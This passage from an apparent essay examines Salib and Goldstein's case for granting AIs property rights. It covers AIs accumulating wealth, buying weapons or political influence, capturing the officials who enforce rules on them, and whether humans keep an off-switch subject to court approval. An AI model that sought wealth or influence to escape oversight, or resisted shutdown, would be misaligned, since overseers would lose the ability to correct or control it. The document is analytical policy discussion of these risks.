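People could repeal AIs' rights whenever they liked. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would then lose the gains from trade. Governments could tax foreign companies, which can't vote, into bankruptcy, but they seldom do because the companies would stop trading. But some governments have seized foreign companies' assets, and Edward I robbed the Jews of England once he had another source of money. A government might do the same to one AI when a newer one could replace it.

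Salib and Goldstein also claim that gains from trade remove the temptation to attack a rival before it grows stronger. In the war example, this is true only if the gains grow fast enough to make up for the AI's growing power. With even odds, people can expect 40 per cent of the current total from fighting today. If they wait until the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, they may have to settle for as little as 8 per cent of the total at that point. Waiting is then worthwhile only if trade has made the total at least five times as large.

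### If AIs buy the rules

Property rights would let AIs grow rich. Suppose they begin with 1 per cent of all wealth and their holdings grow by 20 per cent a year, while everyone else's grow by 3 per cent. They would own half of all wealth after about thirty years. They could spend some of it on weapons or on changing the law.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. It could also require them to report how they use computing power. AIs would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. These duties would have some force because an AI with property can pay a fine. The fines would reflect how much power a breach could bring rather than the harm it had already done. These rules are sensible, but the danger of capture remains because a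 rich AI would most want to influence the officials who enforce them.

Their broader reply is that rights can hardly make matters worse. In their model, conflict is almost certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. This argument depends on conflict being almost certain. If the chance of conflict without rights were only 10 per cent, and people had an even chance of winning, the risk of defeat would be 5 per cent. Rights that halved the chance of conflict but made the AI so rich that people were sure to lose would leave that risk unchanged.

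### Rights and an off-switch

People could also keep some means of hurting an AI that attacked them. Salib and Goldstein think even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would discourage an attack. They think a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips would also discourage one, since the loss of chips would harm an AI more than it would harm most people.

According to an argument published in October 2026, AIs can have private-law rights even if humans keep an off-switch. This is plausible if the law treats the switch like a power of arrest, so that a court must approve its use and the AI keeps its property and a stored copy of itself. If an owner can press the switch whenever he likes, he can demand everything the AI has earned, and the AI's rights are worth little. A perfectly reliable switch would make people safe without any of these rights, but it would also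 leave the AI with no way to punish a broken promise. The AI would then have to depend on human courts to restrain the people holding the switch.
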